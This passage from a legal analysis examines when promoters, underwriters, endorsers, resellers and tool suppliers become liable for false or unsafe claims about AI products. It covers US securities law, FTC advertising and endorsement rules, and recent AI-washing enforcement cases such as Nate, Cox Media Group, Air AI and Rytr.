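So the exchange escaped most of the claims partly because outsiders had persuaded the investors. A suit against those outsiders would still have to meet the New York standard, which a video for a large audience meets less easily than the Florida or California standard.

None of this helps the subscriber who bought shares in the toymaker on the stock exchange. The Supreme Court held in *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995) that section 12(a)(2) applies only to public offerings, and she bought existing shares in an ordinary market trade. Section 12(a)(1) doesn't help her either if the toymaker registered its shares. The promoter could be a statutory seller if he promoted a new public issue of shares or an unregistered "AI trading" scheme. But AI start-ups mostly raise money privately from venture funds and wealthy individuals, under exemptions from registration, and section 12 usually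 doesn't help those buyers.

### False statements, and what the promoter knew

Rule 10b-5 is broader, because it covers any purchase or sale of a security. The subscriber's complaint about the filter that had supposedly never failed a test falls under this rule. Under the Eleventh Circuit's decision in *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission v. Spartan Securities Group, Ltd* (2026), the SEC must prove a material misrepresentation or misleading omission, a connection with the purchase or sale of securities, and *scienter*. "Material" means, roughly, that a reasonable investor would think it important. Scienter means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, severe recklessness. A private investor must also show that she relied on the falsehood and that it caused her loss.

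The part of the rule that investors use most makes it unlawful to "make" an untrue statement. In *Janus* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker is the person with ultimate authority over the statement, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. An investment adviser that helped write a fund's prospectuses had therefore not made the statements in them, much as a speechwriter doesn't make the speech that someone else delivers. For a while, the ruling seemed to protect anyone who passed on another person's lie.

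*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) removed much of that protection. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed prospective investors a claim, supplied by his boss, that a company had $10 million in confirmed assets. The company had recently reported total assets of less than $400,000. Lorenzo's boss was the maker of the statement, but the Supreme Court held that Lorenzo had violated other parts of Rule 10b-5, which forbid fraudulent schemes and practices, because he sent the emails knowing they were false and intending to deceive.

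The *Spartan* decision of 16 January 2026 concerns a brokerage, Spartan, that claimed to be quoting its clients. Two pairs of fraudsters created nineteen shell companies with no real business, intending to sell them as publicly tradeable vehicles. The public couldn't trade the shares until a broker had filed a form with FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, and Spartan filed the forms. For fourteen of the companies, Spartan stated in its covering letters that the company's officers had telephoned Carl Dilley, one of its principals, and that "the issuer described its business as" a vodka distillery, for example, or a coral farm. There was evidence that the officers were friends and relatives of the fraudsters and controlled nothing. Two testified that they had never had any contact with Spartan. One of the fraudsters testified that he had told Spartan from the start that the plan was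 to sell the shells.

Spartan and Dilley argued that, under *Janus*, these statements belonged to the companies. The court held that the story about the telephone calls was Spartan's own statement because Spartan hadn't attributed it to anyone. The letters did attribute a business plan to a company, but the court found that attribution false because the company had never described such a plan to Spartan. The court upheld the jury's verdict, along with penalties of $250,000 each for Spartan and a sister firm and $150,000 each for the two men who ran them, and a ban on any involvement with penny stocks.

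A promoter can write "the toymaker reports that its filter has never failed a test" without becoming the maker of that claim, provided the toymaker did report it. If he knows the claim is false, he may still be liable under *Lorenzo* for spreading it. If he writes "I have been through the test results" and hasn't, he has made a false statement of his own.

In all three cases, the defendant's state of mind could be proved. By contrast, the celebrities who endorsed the crypto exchange FTX apparently didn't understand it. After FTX collapsed, customers sued Tom Brady, Stephen Curry, Larry David and others, seeking about $21 billion beyond the estimated $9.2 billion available in the bankruptcy, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX-Linked Celebrities, Influencers Sidestep Most Claims* (2025). On 7 May 2025, Judge K. Michael Moore in Florida dismissed 12 of their 14 claims.

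According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, five of the claims were for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong. The plaintiffs pointed to red flags, but Moore said that negligence, recklessness or even looking like "idiots" did not amount to knowledge. A claim of securities fraud under California law failed for much the same reason. Two conspiracy claims failed because taking money for promotional content doesn't prove an agreement to defraud. Three consumer protection claims failed because they lacked detail about the alleged deception. The last claim asked for a declaration, which Moore thought would serve no purpose.

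The two surviving claims, under the securities laws of Florida and Oklahoma, don't depend on what the celebrities knew. Those laws cover people who help to sell unregistered securities. Florida's applies to those who do so as the seller's partners or agents, and Moore couldn't decide at that stage whether the celebrities were FTX's agents, because that was a question of fact. He also allowed the plaintiffs to replead the dismissed claims. Several defendants, including O'Neal, had settled or agreed to settle by then.

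The strict liability claims against crypto promoters depend on the tokens being unregistered securities, whereas shares in a listed AI company are registered. Someone who sincerely repeats the company's exaggerations and discloses any payment will therefore seldom be liable to investors. He is safer if he never investigates than if he investigates carefully and finds reasons for doubt, which is close to the perverse incentive that Zittrain describes in the case of Prodigy's message boards.

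### Underwriters

Section 11 gives outsiders the reverse incentive. When a company sells shares to the public, it files a *registration statement* describing its business, finances and risks. If that document misstates a material fact or omits one that it had to include, buyers can sue the issuer, its directors, those who signed the document, the accountants and other experts who certified parts of it, and every underwriter. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, and they usually don't have to show that they read the document.

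The issuer has almost no defence. Underwriters and directors can plead *due diligence* if they made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe that the statement was true. For parts that an expert certified, such as audited accounts, a non-expert needs only to have had no reasonable ground for disbelief. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the early case on what an investigation involves, the court held that it was not enough for the underwriters to ask management sensible questions and receive reassuring answers without checking them against the company's own papers.

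In Kraakman's terms, an underwriter is a well-placed gatekeeper. It has access to the company, can refuse the deal, and can be liable for up to the full price of the shares it underwrote. If the toymaker's registration statement praised the filter, a bank that asked for the test results and read them would be much safer from liability than one that took the toymaker's word. A promoter who only makes videos about the offering isn't on section 11's list of possible defendants, although he may be a statutory seller.

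### Who has been charged over AI

*AI washing* means making false or exaggerated claims about what a company's AI is or does. The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed to use machine learning to predict which companies were "about to make it big", and Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. They paid $225,000 and $175,000, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The SEC charged them under a statute that applies only to investment advisers.

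Albert Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete online purchases without human help, and raised more than $40 million. The government alleges that he claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% when the true rate of automation was "effectively zero", and that contractors in a Philippine call centre, and later one in Romania, placed the orders by hand. He allegedly gave investors' orders priority so that the app would seem to work smoothly, and restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate. Saniger pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel reported in June 2026 that the criminal court had set a status conference for 5 November, so a verdict was still some way off. The case may become the first over AI disclosures to go to trial rather than settle.

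A cruder case did go to trial in 2026. Brent Kovar told investors that his company, Profit Connect, ran artificial intelligence software on powerful computers, and took in about $24 million from at least 400 of them. In August a Nevada jury convicted him of what prosecutors described as a classic Ponzi scheme, according to *Las Vegas Entrepreneur Found Guilty In Multimillion Dollar Crypto Investment Fraud* (Faridi, 2026).

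These and the other prominent cases are in the table.

| Business | Defendants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser | The company | $225,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser | The company | $175,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Joonko, AI hiring | Founder | Civil and criminal charges, June 2024 |
| Kubient, detection of advertising fraud | Former chief executive and other insiders | Chief executive pleaded guilty; a year and a day in prison |
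| Rimar Capital, AI trading | The firm, its owner and a board member | $310,000 in penalties, October 2024; owner also gave up about $214,000 |
| AllHere, school chatbots | Founder | Indictment, November 2024 |
| Presto, drive-through ordering | The company | Order to stop, no penalty, January 2025 |
| Nate, shopping app | Founder | Not-guilty plea; no verdict reported |
| iLearningEngines, business automation | Chief executive and finance chief | Indictment, April 2026 |
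| Profit Connect, investment scheme | Founder | Conviction, August 2026 |

In all ten cases, the defendants were the company or its insiders, never an outside promoter. The list is incomplete, but a pattern this uniform is unlikely to be an accident of which cases were included.

The usual pattern of the frauds, in which the founder pitches to investors directly, explains some of it. For example, the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) announced charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft against AllHere's founder, who had pitched to the investors. A founder who raises money from a few dozen funds doesn't need an influencer. The SEC charged celebrities over crypto tokens, which had to be sold to crowds of small buyers.

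The lies were also mostly about whether the AI existed or worked as described. Presto told investors that its voice system had removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, when the great majority of orders needed human help. Quinn Emanuel sees no new legal theory in these cases and compares them with older ones, such as that of Nikola, an electric lorry maker that filmed a prototype that seemed to be driving along a road but was rolling downhill.

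The SEC has been less visible lately. Quinn Emanuel's survey lists no SEC case over AI claims begun in the first half of 2026, though the survey is incomplete, as it also omits Presto and Rimar. Federal prosecutors brought the new 2026 charges in the table. The SEC's head of enforcement calls the agency's approach "back to basics", with a focus on fraud in offerings, accounting and disclosure, which easily covers AI washing.

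### What investors have sued over

Private suits far outnumber enforcement cases. Most are *class actions*, in which a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought in a given period. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), which draws on data compiled with Stanford Law School, counted 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and 15 in 2024. The 2026 suits made up about 13% of the class actions filed in that half-year, excluding those over mergers.

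AI-related cases make up a much larger share by value. Cornerstone measures the fall in a company's stock market value around the day the alleged truth came out, and AI-related cases accounted for $385 billion of the $529 billion total. These falls aren't an estimate of damages, since shares fall for many reasons and no court has found that these companies lied. A few giant companies also dominate the figures. Two AI cases accounted for two-thirds of the total for all suits on Cornerstone's other measure, which counts the fall from the highest point in the period a suit covers.

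*AI-related securities litigation* (2026), by the consultancy Charles River Associates, used a broader definition and found 87 cases between 2021 and March 2026, including 23 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Some cases included more than one type of allegation. The most common, in 67 cases, was that the company had misled investors about demand for its AI products or its ability to make money from them. AI washing was second, with 37 cases. For example, investors in Innodata allege that the company advertised AI expertise but actually supplied manual labour to companies that did AI.

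CRA found claims under section 11, the ground that exposes underwriters to liability, in 22 of the 87 AI cases, about 25%. Seven of those also included a claim under section 12(a)(2). In most years, section 11 claims were more common in AI cases than in securities class actions generally. But 13 of the 22 date from 2021 and 2022, after a boom in new listings. From 2023 onwards, only nine of 60 AI cases included a section 11 claim, or 15%. Cornerstone counted 15 AI cases in the first half of 2026. All of them relied on section 10(b), the part of the 1934 Act behind Rule 10b-5, and only one included a section 11 claim.

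CRA doesn't settle on a reason for the higher rate overall. It suggests that AI companies may make up much of the market for new shares, that their shares may have fallen further after listing, or that offering documents describing a new technology may attract more scrutiny. The trend since 2022 means that most AI class actions require proof of scienter and pose little risk to underwriters. That could change quickly, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in June 2026.

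### Unsafe AI that nobody lied about

All of these grounds require a falsehood or a misleading omission, except the rules on registration and paid praise. Suppose the toymaker's prospectus states that the owl sometimes tells children where to find matches, that its filter fails more often in long conversations, and that a serious injury could bankrupt the company. Investors would probably pay less for the shares, and they would have no claim when a child got burned. Securities law is meant to work this way, but the disclosure would not make the owl any safer.

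SpaceX's share offering of June 2026 looked like a good test of how far securities law reaches AI safety, because SpaceX had bought the AI developer xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion. SpaceX listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion. Four days later SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, wrote to the SEC that the filing had left out key facts about xAI. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) lists the alleged omissions: the departure of most of xAI's co-founders by late March, Elon Musk's statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", and any discussion of testing whether xAI's assets had lost value.

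These complaints are about staff and accounting, not the safety of xAI's models. They are also not findings against SpaceX. SOC owned no SpaceX shares, its letter was not a lawsuit, and the SEC declined to comment on a specific company. Still, when SOC looked for omissions, it picked the ones most likely to affect the value of the shares, which is what the law protects.

A company can violate securities law by hiding a safety problem that is big enough to matter to investors. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had already identified a safety issue with its flight-control software. The SEC charged Boeing with misleading investors, and in 2022 the company agreed to pay $200 million. An AI developer could face the same charge if it praised its safeguards while withholding test results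 that showed them failing.

Silence is harder to sue over than a false statement. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission doesn't violate Rule 10b-5(b), which covers untrue and misleading statements. The omission has to make something the company did say misleading. Section 11 also covers the omission of facts that a registration statement was required to include. So if the toymaker never mentions its filter, it may be safe from a Rule 10b-5(b) suit over its ordinary announcements but still liable for leaving the same bad test results out of a registration statement.

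Materiality also depends on a company's size, which favours the largest developers. A $5 million award for the burned child would take a quarter of the toymaker's assets, and any investor would want to know about that risk. The same award is about one fifteen-thousandth of what SpaceX raised in its offering. A large company's unsafe model becomes material only if it causes widespread harm, a regulator threatens drastic action, or customers start to leave. CRA put 25 of its 87 cases under AI limitations or failures and 24 under risk disclosures, the two categories closest to safety. But those suits also seek compensation for losses on shares, and an investor who sold before the news came out has lost nothing, however much harm the product caused.

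The underwriters of the next big offerings are therefore the people most likely to examine AI safety because of securities law. A bank selling shares in a company whose main product is an AI model needs evidence for the registration statement's claims about how the model behaves. But if the bank finds a serious weakness, it can protect itself by having the company disclose it.

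## When recommending or advertising an AI product makes someone liable

When a parent buys a toy owl because the video maker praised its filter, the main federal rule is section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It applies to the toymaker, a shop that writes its own advertisements, an advertising agency and a paid reviewer, but what each must have known to be liable varies a good deal.

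### Deception, and evidence before the claim

The FTC's policy statement on advertising (2016) summarises the test the agency has used since 1983. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is *material*, meaning that it would probably affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, so its case is much easier to prove than an investor's under Rule 10b-5. Claims about safety and performance normally count as material. A factual claim such as "the filter has never failed a test" could mislead a reasonable parent, while "your child's new best friend" is too vague to do so.

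FTC policy also requires advertisers and advertising agencies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, a duty called *substantiation*. The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim, but the FTC expects an advertiser to have at least as much as it says it has, so a toymaker that cites laboratory tests must have them.

A claim can therefore break the law even if it turns out to be true. Suppose the toymaker announces, without measuring anything, that its filter blocks 99% of unsuitable questions, and a test the following year happens to find 99%. The announcement was still deceptive, because parents reasonably took the figure to mean that somebody had checked. For AI products, this rule probably matters more than the ban on plain lies, since sellers often don't know how well their products work. Even a seller that has tested its filter on 500 typed questions has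 little evidence of how it will handle a six-year-old who has been chatting for forty minutes.

### What an endorser answers for

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) apply section 5 to people who recommend products. The guides are the agency's interpretation of the law, not law themselves, so the FTC still has to prove a violation of section 5 in each case. A person can endorse a product without praising it in words. For example, a student whom a developer pays to stream its new video game endorses the game by appearing to enjoy it.

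Endorsers may be liable for failing to disclose a connection with the advertiser that their audience wouldn't expect, such as a fee or a free product. The disclosure has to be hard to miss. If a video recommends a product in both speech and pictures, the disclosure should appear in both. It isn't enough to put it only on the reviewer's profile page or where viewers have to click "more" to see it.

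Separately, if an advertisement says or implies that the endorser uses the product, the endorser must really have been using it at the time. In the FTC's example, a radio presenter breaks this rule by talking about enjoying coffee from a certain machine every morning when she has tried it only at the manufacturer's demonstration.

An endorser may be liable for a claim that she knows or should know is deceptive. If she isn't an expert, she may also be liable for a performance claim that contradicts her own experience, or for one that goes beyond her experience and that the advertiser neither made nor approved. In one of the Guides' hypothetical examples, a celebrity watches a roaster undercook five chickens and then tells viewers that it cooks them perfectly in twenty minutes. In another, an influencer tells followers that a lotion cures eczema, though the advertiser never told her so. The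 celebrity may be liable for lying, and the influencer for having no reasonable basis for her claim.

An advertiser is liable for misleading claims made through its endorsers, and may be liable even when the endorser is not. The Guides advise advertisers to instruct their endorsers, monitor them and correct any problems. These steps make a case less likely but do not rule one out. Advertising agencies, public relations firms and review brokers may be liable for helping to create or spread endorsements that they know or should know are deceptive, and for hiring and directing endorsers who fail to disclose their pay.

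### The phone that the radio hosts hadn't used

The best test of these rules so far involved advertisements for Google's Pixel 4 phone. In 2019 Google hired iHeartMedia, the largest owner of radio stations in the United States, and 11 other radio networks to have presenters endorse the phone. Google supplied first-person scripts that called it "my favorite phone camera out there" and praised its voice assistant. According to the FTC, the presenters recorded and aired most of the advertisements before they received a phone. Stations ran nearly 29,000 of these endorsements in 2019 and 2020.

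Google and iHeartMedia settled with the FTC and seven states in November 2022. The FTC's orders barred both companies from misrepresenting an endorser's experience again but required no payment. The states received $9.4 million in penalties, more than three times what Google had paid iHeartMedia for the campaign. That fee was more than $2.6 million, according to Inside Privacy's *Google and iHeartMedia Reach Settlements with FTC and States for Deceptive Endorsements*.

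The FTC charged Google and iHeartMedia but none of the presenters. The presenters must have known that they had never used the phone, so the Guides would have supported a case against them. But suing a local radio host would have added little, because one order against iHeartMedia covers every presenter on more than 850 stations, and the script came from Google. iHeartMedia supplied presenters whom listeners trusted, but it didn't make or sell the phone. The case shows that the FTC can charge a paid intermediary alongside the maker.

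### The video maker

Suppose the video maker has played with the owl for a month. She says aloud and on screen that the toymaker paid her, and repeats its claim that the filter has never failed a test. The claim is false, but she believes it. She is probably not liable, because the claim came from the toymaker and neither her own use of the owl nor anything else gave her reason to doubt it. The toymaker is liable for the claim whether or not she is.

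She can be liable if the facts change slightly. If the owl described how to strike a match while she was filming, and she cut that part and called the toy safe, she is in the same position as the celebrity with the chickens. If she adds a claim of her own, such as "you can leave a four-year-old alone with it", she resembles the influencer with the lotion.

It also matters whether the reviewer is an expert, which the Guides define as someone whose experience, study or training gives them knowledge superior to that of ordinary people. A reviewer who presents herself as a toy-safety specialist would presumably qualify, and would then have to examine the owl as thoroughly as such a specialist normally would. But a specialist in choking hazards may know no more about chatbots than her viewers do, and nobody has settled what a proper examination involves when the toy contains a language model.

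Experts can protect themselves from liability by asking for evidence. In another of the FTC's examples, a dermatologist asks an acne treatment's manufacturer for its evidence, receives a sound study, and calls the treatment "clinically proven". The manufacturer has hidden a larger study that found no benefit, so it is liable and the dermatologist isn't. If the study she received had obvious flaws, she would be liable, because a dermatologist should have noticed them. An ordinary influencer who repeats approved claims has much less reason to ask, which is a milder form of the stock promoter's perverse incentive.

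An AI product can change after a review, so the owl on sale may differ from the one she reviewed. The Guides let an advertiser keep using a celebrity's or expert's endorsement only while it has good reason to believe that the endorser still holds that view. A material change in the product, such as a new formula for a house paint, is a reason to ask again. An old post can stay up if its date is clear, but sharing it again counts as a new recommendation. A toymaker that changes the owl's language model in February should therefore contact a celebrity reviewer before reusing her November video, and perhaps again after the next change.

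### What the FTC has charged AI sellers with

The FTC has applied these ordinary rules to AI with little adjustment, though it has tested their limits, for instance with a July 2026 proposal on chatbots that pursue "ideological objectives" (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). Almost all of its AI cases ended in settlements, so the table's third column lists allegations.

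| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, legal documents | Its "AI lawyer" performed like a human one | It never tested this | $193,000 |
| Evolv, weapons scanners | AI detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | Scanners missed weapons and flagged laptops | No payment; some schools could cancel |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | Free of gender and racial bias | It lacked the evidence | No payment |
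| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text | No payment |
| Click Profit, online stores | AI would help the stores earn a steady income | Over a fifth of its Amazon stores earned nothing | $20.8 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Growth Cave, online courses | Software automates "nearly 100%" of the work | Users did much of it by hand | Ban on false AI claims |
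| Air AI, telephone agents | Replaces human staff and earns buyers large sums | It often couldn't place calls or take down email addresses | $18 million judgment, $50,000 payable |
| Cox Media Group, targeted advertising | AI finds buyers from conversations near their devices | It resold email lists | $880,000 |

Workado's case shows that a claim about an AI product can be misleading even if no one invented a figure. Its detector relied on a model trained on academic writing, but the company sold it for use on all sorts of text. On general text, the detector did barely better than chance.

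According to the FTC, DoNotPay had neither tested its service against the work of human lawyers nor hired lawyers to check the results. The final order requires the company to tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement.

The change of administration in 2025 has not stopped these cases. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose software wrote reviews, but DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) finds that the agency has taken the same approach to deceptive AI claims across administrations. The Growth Cave order reuses language from orders in cases that the previous leadership brought.

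### A reseller that spoke for itself

Cox Media Group, an American media company, is the clearest example of an intermediary having to pay for claims it made about AI. From 2023 it sold small businesses a service called Active Listening under its own name, though a smaller firm, MindSift, supplied it. Cox promised on its website to identify buyers from casual conversations picked up by their phones and televisions. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, the site read, "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI." The service did not listen to conversations, and the AI did not exist. Customers got lists of email addresses bought from data brokers and sold at a large markup, and only a fraction of the people on the lists lived nearby.

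Much of Cox's sales pitch had come from its supplier, MindSift. The FTC alleges in *In the Matter of MindSift LLC* that MindSift gave Cox marketing copy, suggested that Cox's staff ask customers "Where do you want us to listen?" and ghost-wrote answers to sceptical customers. The FTC still pursued Cox. It didn't allege that Cox knew the claims were false, and it didn't need to, because Cox had made them to its own customers about a service it was selling. Cox agreed to pay $880,000. MindSift and a third firm, 1010 Digital Works, agreed to pay $25,000 each, and the FTC said that the money would go to Cox's customers. The FTC (2026) announced that the orders became final in August 2026.

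A reseller that writes or adopts advertisements for an AI product takes on an advertiser's liability, which is heavier than an endorser's. If a shop merely stocks the owl, the FTC has little to charge it with under section 5. But if the shop claims in its catalogue that the filter has never failed a test, it needs a reasonable basis for that claim. In Cox's case, the FTC noted that even if the service had worked as advertised, collecting people's conversations without proper consent would itself have violated section 5.

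### Buyers who paid to become resellers

Air AI sold software that supposedly held phone conversations like a human sales agent, along with licences to resell it. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) puts the price of a licence at $25,000 to $100,000. Licence holders could use the product, market it to other businesses and take a share of what Air AI earned from the calls. In one marketing video, Air AI told them that a single large client could pay them $1 million a month.

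Many licence holders couldn't resell Air AI's product. One spent months building a test agent for a construction company, to answer questions about floor plans and book meetings. The agent read out parts of its script that weren't meant to be spoken, hung up on people and made up answers. He decided he couldn't show it to the client. Air AI had promised refunds to dissatisfied buyers but rarely paid them. In August 2024 one of the owners emailed several customers that the company was out of cash, but it kept selling licences.

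The FTC rightly treated these people as victims. But their licences also made them part of the supply chain. If a licence holder had repeated Air AI's claims to the construction company, he would have been making them to his own customer, much as Cox did. The man who gave up after months of testing lost his money but protected himself and the construction company. Others with a loan to repay might not have tested so carefully.

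### State actions

State attorneys general also bring cases under their states' laws against deceptive trade practices. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarised patients' conditions for staff at at least four major Texas hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a plausible statement that the model has made up. The attorney general's investigation found that the company's advertised figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing. It agreed that if it advertises such figures, it will either explain what they mean and how it calculates them or hire an independent auditor to check them.

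Like the FTC's case, that one concerned what the company said, and Texas announced no injury to any patient. Recent state actions come closer to involving injury. In August 2025 Texas opened an investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under its consumer protection law, alleging that the company had exposed children to serious harm while presenting its product as harmless. Both actions are against companies that run their own chatbots.

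### Who gets charged, and for what harm

The FTC (2025) named eight cases of this kind in a list of its achievements on AI: Automators, Rytr, DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Empire Holdings, FBA Machine, IntelliVision and Evolv. Workado, Click Profit, Growth Cave, Air AI and Cox bring the total to thirteen. In twelve, the defendants were companies selling their own product or scheme, and sometimes those companies' owners. The thirteenth was against a reseller, Cox, and its two suppliers. None was against an outside promoter, which matches the record in securities law.

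When the FTC has pursued individual influencers over other products, it has mostly sent them warning letters. In 2020 it sued Teami, a company that sold "detox" teas through Instagram, but sent letters to ten of the influencers who had promoted the teas, including the rapper Cardi B. Its first complaint against individual influencers, in 2017, named two men who had praised a gambling website without disclosing that they owned it.

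European law covers promoters somewhat more readily. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to anyone who acts on behalf of a trader, and the European Commission's guidance treats influencers who regularly promote products as traders themselves. In December 2023 Italy's competition authority fined two companies belonging to the influencer Chiara Ferragni more than €1 million over a branded Christmas cake, because the publicity suggested that each purchase would help a children's hospital. It also fined the baker €420,000. The case did not involve AI, but the same reasoning could apply to promotions of AI products.

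Most of the thirteen American cases are about lost money. Seven concerned schemes that promised buyers an income. Automators, for example, drew $22 million from consumers with claims about profits and AI, according to the FTC. In four more, customers paid for a product or service that fell short of the claims. The Rytr order concerned harm to readers of fake reviews.

Only Evolv's case involved a bodily injury. Its scanners missed a seven-inch knife at a school in Utica, New York, in October 2022, and a student was stabbed with it. The school district's superintendent told the BBC that the system "truly, truly does not find knives". Holyoak (2024) wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the settlement protected children and teenagers as well as the schools that bought the scanners. It did so by stopping unsupported claims and letting some schools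 out of long contracts. It gave nothing to the injured student, who had bought nothing and would have to seek compensation under other law.

Other harms have so far led only to inquiries. In 2025 the FTC ordered several companies that run companion chatbots to report on their advertising and safety. In late September 2026 it opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers, according to a CNBC report relayed in Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026). Both inquiries again target developers rather than the people who recommend their products.

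### Why so little money comes back

For decades the FTC used section 13(b) of the FTC Act to seek injunctions and refunds together, directly in federal court. The Supreme Court unanimously ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a payday loan case in which the lower court had ordered $1.27 billion in repayment. The Court pointed out that section 13(b) mentions injunctions but not monetary relief.

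The FTC's remaining ways to get money are slower or narrower. Under section 19 of the FTC Act, it can ask a court for refunds if the defendant broke one of the agency's specific rules. If no rule was broken, it first has to win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can seek civil penalties, currently up to $53,088 for each violation, from a company that breaches an existing order or knowingly breaks a rule. Companies can also agree to pay, as DoNotPay and Cox did, but they negotiate knowing how hard it would be for the FTC to force them to. State attorneys general don't need the FTC Act to obtain money from companies, which helps to explain why the Google settlement paid the states and not the FTC.

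This probably affects which AI cases the FTC brings. Its telemarketing and business opportunity rules fit schemes that promise people an income, and it relied on both against Air AI. No comparable rule covers a false claim about the accuracy of a text detector or the reliability of a toy's filter.

A rule that allows refunds doesn't help customers when the defendant can't pay. Air AI took in about $19 million. The court order includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because the company and its owners couldn't pay, and settled for $50,000. That is about a quarter of a cent for each dollar customers lost. The suspension holds only if the owners' sworn statements about their finances are accurate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026). The order also bans them from selling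 business opportunities, which may help future customers more than the $50,000 helps past ones.

In October 2026 the FTC sent more than $15.8 million to users of Cleo AI, a cash-advance app, Newsroom America reported. The company could pay, and a separate statute allows refunds for subscriptions that are hard to cancel, which were part of the case. The claims at issue weren't about AI.

A newer rule makes it easier for the FTC to recover money from the owl's toymaker for a lie about whether a reviewer tried the owl than for a lie about whether the owl is safe. Since October 2024 the FTC has prohibited businesses from buying or spreading testimonials when they know or should know that the speaker never used the product. If the toymaker hired a reviewer who had never used the owl, the agency could seek refunds, and penalties if the violation was knowing. If the reviewer had used it for a month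 and the toymaker's false claim was about the filter, the FTC would still have to take the slow route.

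## When supplying a tool for deception or abuse makes someone liable

In most of the cases so far, the defendant made the false claim itself. A firm also breaks the FTC Act if it supplies others with the means to deceive consumers, under what is called the *means and instrumentalities* rule. Suppose the toymaker prints a leaflet falsely claiming that the owl's filter has never failed a test, and shops hand it to parents. The toymaker is liable even though it hasn't spoken to any parent.

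*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces the rule to the Supreme Court case *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922). A clothing company had falsely labelled its products as wool. It argued that it had fooled nobody because the retailers it sold to knew the labels were false. The Court held the company responsible because it had given the retailers the means to defraud their customers. Courts later applied the same idea to suppliers that had made no false statement at all, which is the version that matters for AI tools.

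### Leaflets, lottery boards and a famous name

In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* of December 2025, the FTC recognised three situations in which the rule applies. In the simplest, a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material and they use it on consumers. In *Regina Corp. v. FTC* (1963), a manufacturer gave retailers a deceptive list price, which they repeated to shoppers. The owl leaflet and the sales copy that MindSift wrote for Cox both fit this pattern.

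A supplier is also liable if its product is inherently deceptive. For decades the FTC pursued the makers of punch boards and push cards, which shops used for illegal lotteries. A modern equivalent would be a website that sells "tested for child safety" badges to toymakers without testing anything. The FTC wouldn't need to show what the website knew about any particular toymaker, because the badge has no honest use.

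In the last situation, the product has honest uses, and the supplier is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the Act. In *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), the clockmaker Waltham licensed its well-known name to a firm that led buyers to believe Waltham had made the firm's clocks. Licensing a name is normally innocent, but Waltham knew about the fraud and did nothing to stop it.

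Ferguson concedes that the doctrine looks less coherent on closer examination. The FTC and the courts have sometimes treated it as primary liability and sometimes as secondary liability, which usually requires more proof of what the defendant knew.

### Rytr and its reviews

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 templates for texts such as emails, blog posts and song lyrics. One template, available from April 2021, wrote testimonials and reviews. The user typed a few keywords and chose a tone and a level of "creativity". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the tool made up the rest. Given only "this product" and "dog shampoo", it wrote as a delighted dog owner whose pet now shed less hair. When asked for a review of a roofing company, it invented a reviewer who was a roofer.

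In September 2024, the FTC charged Rytr with supplying the means to deceive and with engaging in an *unfair* practice by offering the tool. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The commissioners split three to two, with Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting.

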